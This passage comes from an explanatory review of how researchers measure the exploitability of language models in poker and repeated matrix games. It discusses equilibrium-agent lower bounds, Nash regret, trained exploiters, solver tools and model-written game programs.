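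Li and colleagues point out that all three models with PokerSkill lost less than Slumbot did. GPT-5.5 lost less than Slumbot even without PokerSkill. These results do not show that any of the models would beat Slumbot in a match, or that any of them is less exploitable than Slumbot.

### Why a small loss proves little

As in the matches against Cepheus, a model's loss to an equilibrium agent is only a lower bound on its exploitability, and often a loose one. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. The first is an action that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent. The second is playing an equilibrium action too often or too rarely, like always folding the queen in the Kuhn example. Their benchmark detects only the first kind because their agent does not adapt to its opponent.

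The simple players in the table show how much this can matter. GTO Wizard's agent won about 2.4 big blinds per hand against a player who always calls. Lisý and Bowling calculated that the exact best response wins 50 with the same stacks of 200 big blinds, so the equilibrium agent won only about a twentieth of the maximum. The bound is much tighter for the player who always folds, at 646 mbb per hand out of a possible 750. Slumbot lost 194 mbb per hand to the equilibrium agent, while local best response had won more than 4,000 from its 2016 version.

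Provost and colleagues suspect that the language models are highly exploitable because they seldom mix their actions. Before the first shared cards appear, for example, GPT-5.3 answers a raise with another raise only when it holds one of the very best hands. An opponent who knew this could fold nearly every hand to that second raise, but a fixed equilibrium policy cannot adjust. The researchers also found that GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit.

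Most results for the newest models come from play against one another. In poker ratings published by Plomecka and colleagues in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led 28 models with an Elo rating of 439. Their method reduces each series of hands to a win, a draw or a loss, so the ratings don't even give a lower bound on exploitability.

### Regret in repeated matrix games

In a repeated matrix game, researchers can score the whole sequence of play, including any adaptation. If $v$ is the value of the game to the model, its Nash regret over $T$ rounds is

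$$T v - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top A\, y_t$$

where $A$ holds the model's payoffs and $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the players' policies in round $t$. This measures how far the model's expected winnings fall short of what an equilibrium policy guarantees. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a demanding reference point. Its algorithm starts without knowing the payoffs and sees only its own payoff and the opponent's action after each round, yet its total regret grows only as a power of $\log T$, even against an adaptive opponent.

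Low regret may mean only that the opponent was weak. Always playing rock against an opponent who always plays scissors gives a regret of $-T$, even though no policy is more exploitable. Researchers could use a tougher opponent, such as one that plays a best response to the model's past moves, as in fictitious play. After the first round, this opponent would win every round against a model that always plays rock.

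That opponent counts moves but ignores their order. If the model cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and the opponent breaks ties in the same order, the model wins one round in three and never loses. An opponent that noticed the cycle could win every round. Regret is therefore also a lower bound on what a better opponent could win.

A model may also recall the answer to a matrix game, because these games are small and well known. The training method in *Equilibrium Residuals* avoids this by drawing new payoffs each time. Even a model that predicts its opponent correctly may not respond well. Kingston and colleagues cite a finding by Akata and colleagues that GPT-4 could predict an opponent's alternating moves but failed to act on the prediction.

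### Training an exploiter

A better test is to train an opponent against the frozen model. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to play the game Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort. The learner's reward rose during training while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. GPT-5 nano was vulnerable in the same way. Another frozen opponent, trained to answer cooperation with cooperation, resisted this, and the learner found that its best response was to cooperate. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the results do not measure exploitability in the strict sense.

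Exploiters are harder to build in hold'em. Local best response needs the model's action probabilities for each of the 1,326 hands it might hold. Even at temperature 0, that takes up to 1,326 calls per decision. A learned exploiter needs only the results of play, but a million practice hands against GPT-5.4 would cost about $383,000 at the price Provost and colleagues paid.

Playing language models against an existing agent can reveal some of their weaknesses without training an exploiter. Dewey and colleagues played their Liar's Poker agent, Solly, against two OpenAI models for 1,000 hands each. At a dollar a hand, Solly won $19 ± 3 per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and $9 ± 3 from o3. Both models chose their bids deterministically from the odds and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Solly was not trained to exploit these habits, so an exploiter like the ones that beat Solly could probably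 win more.

### When the model can call or write a solver

Dai and colleagues first tried to teach a model equilibrium play by fine-tuning it on about 5,000 worked examples, then using reinforcement learning with rewards based on a solver's regrets. The model's explanations improved, but its play remained too weak. They then built ToolPoker, which teaches a model to call a solver that returns recommended actions, chances of winning and likely opposing hands. They report that it outplays their other language-model agents and that its explanations follow game theory more closely.

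If such a model always followed the solver's probabilities, its exploitability would equal the solver's. Any difference would measure how reliably the model calls the tool and carries out the answer. To carry out the answer, the model needs a way to randomise, such as a random-number generator. If the solver recommends folding two times in three and the model always takes the more frequent action, it makes the same mistake with the queen as before.

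An agent that runs no solver can still be given much of its strategy. PokerSkill runs no solver during play, but its library, which draws on its writers' study of equilibrium play, includes tables of how often to raise, call or fold in 12 situations before the first shared cards. Dewey and colleagues found that giving a language model Solly's policy as a guide improved its play and reduced the number of tokens it used. Such results show how well a model uses expert advice, but they are weak evidence of what it could work out by itself.

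A language model can also write a program that plays the game. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, had models write poker programs over five rounds of revision, then entered the programs in six-player tournaments. Hennes and colleagues had a model write each best response as code. A finished program makes exploitability easier to measure, because researchers can query it at every information set with very little computation. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* reports exact exploitability for game-playing algorithms that models wrote.

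When a language model writes a program to play a small game, the program's low exploitability may show little more than that the model knows CFR. The algorithm is short and widely published, and *StratFormer* reports that a million iterations of OpenSpiel's version bring exploitability in Leduc poker below 10⁻⁶. This is not a problem if the goal is only a strong player. To find out whether the model can reason about hidden information, evaluators should test it without code or a solver and report any results with tools separately. Unfamiliar rules would make it harder for the model to rely on a memorised strategy, but a model that can write code could still solve the new game. In no-limit hold'em, where solvers run during play, the result would also depend on the time limit and the computer.
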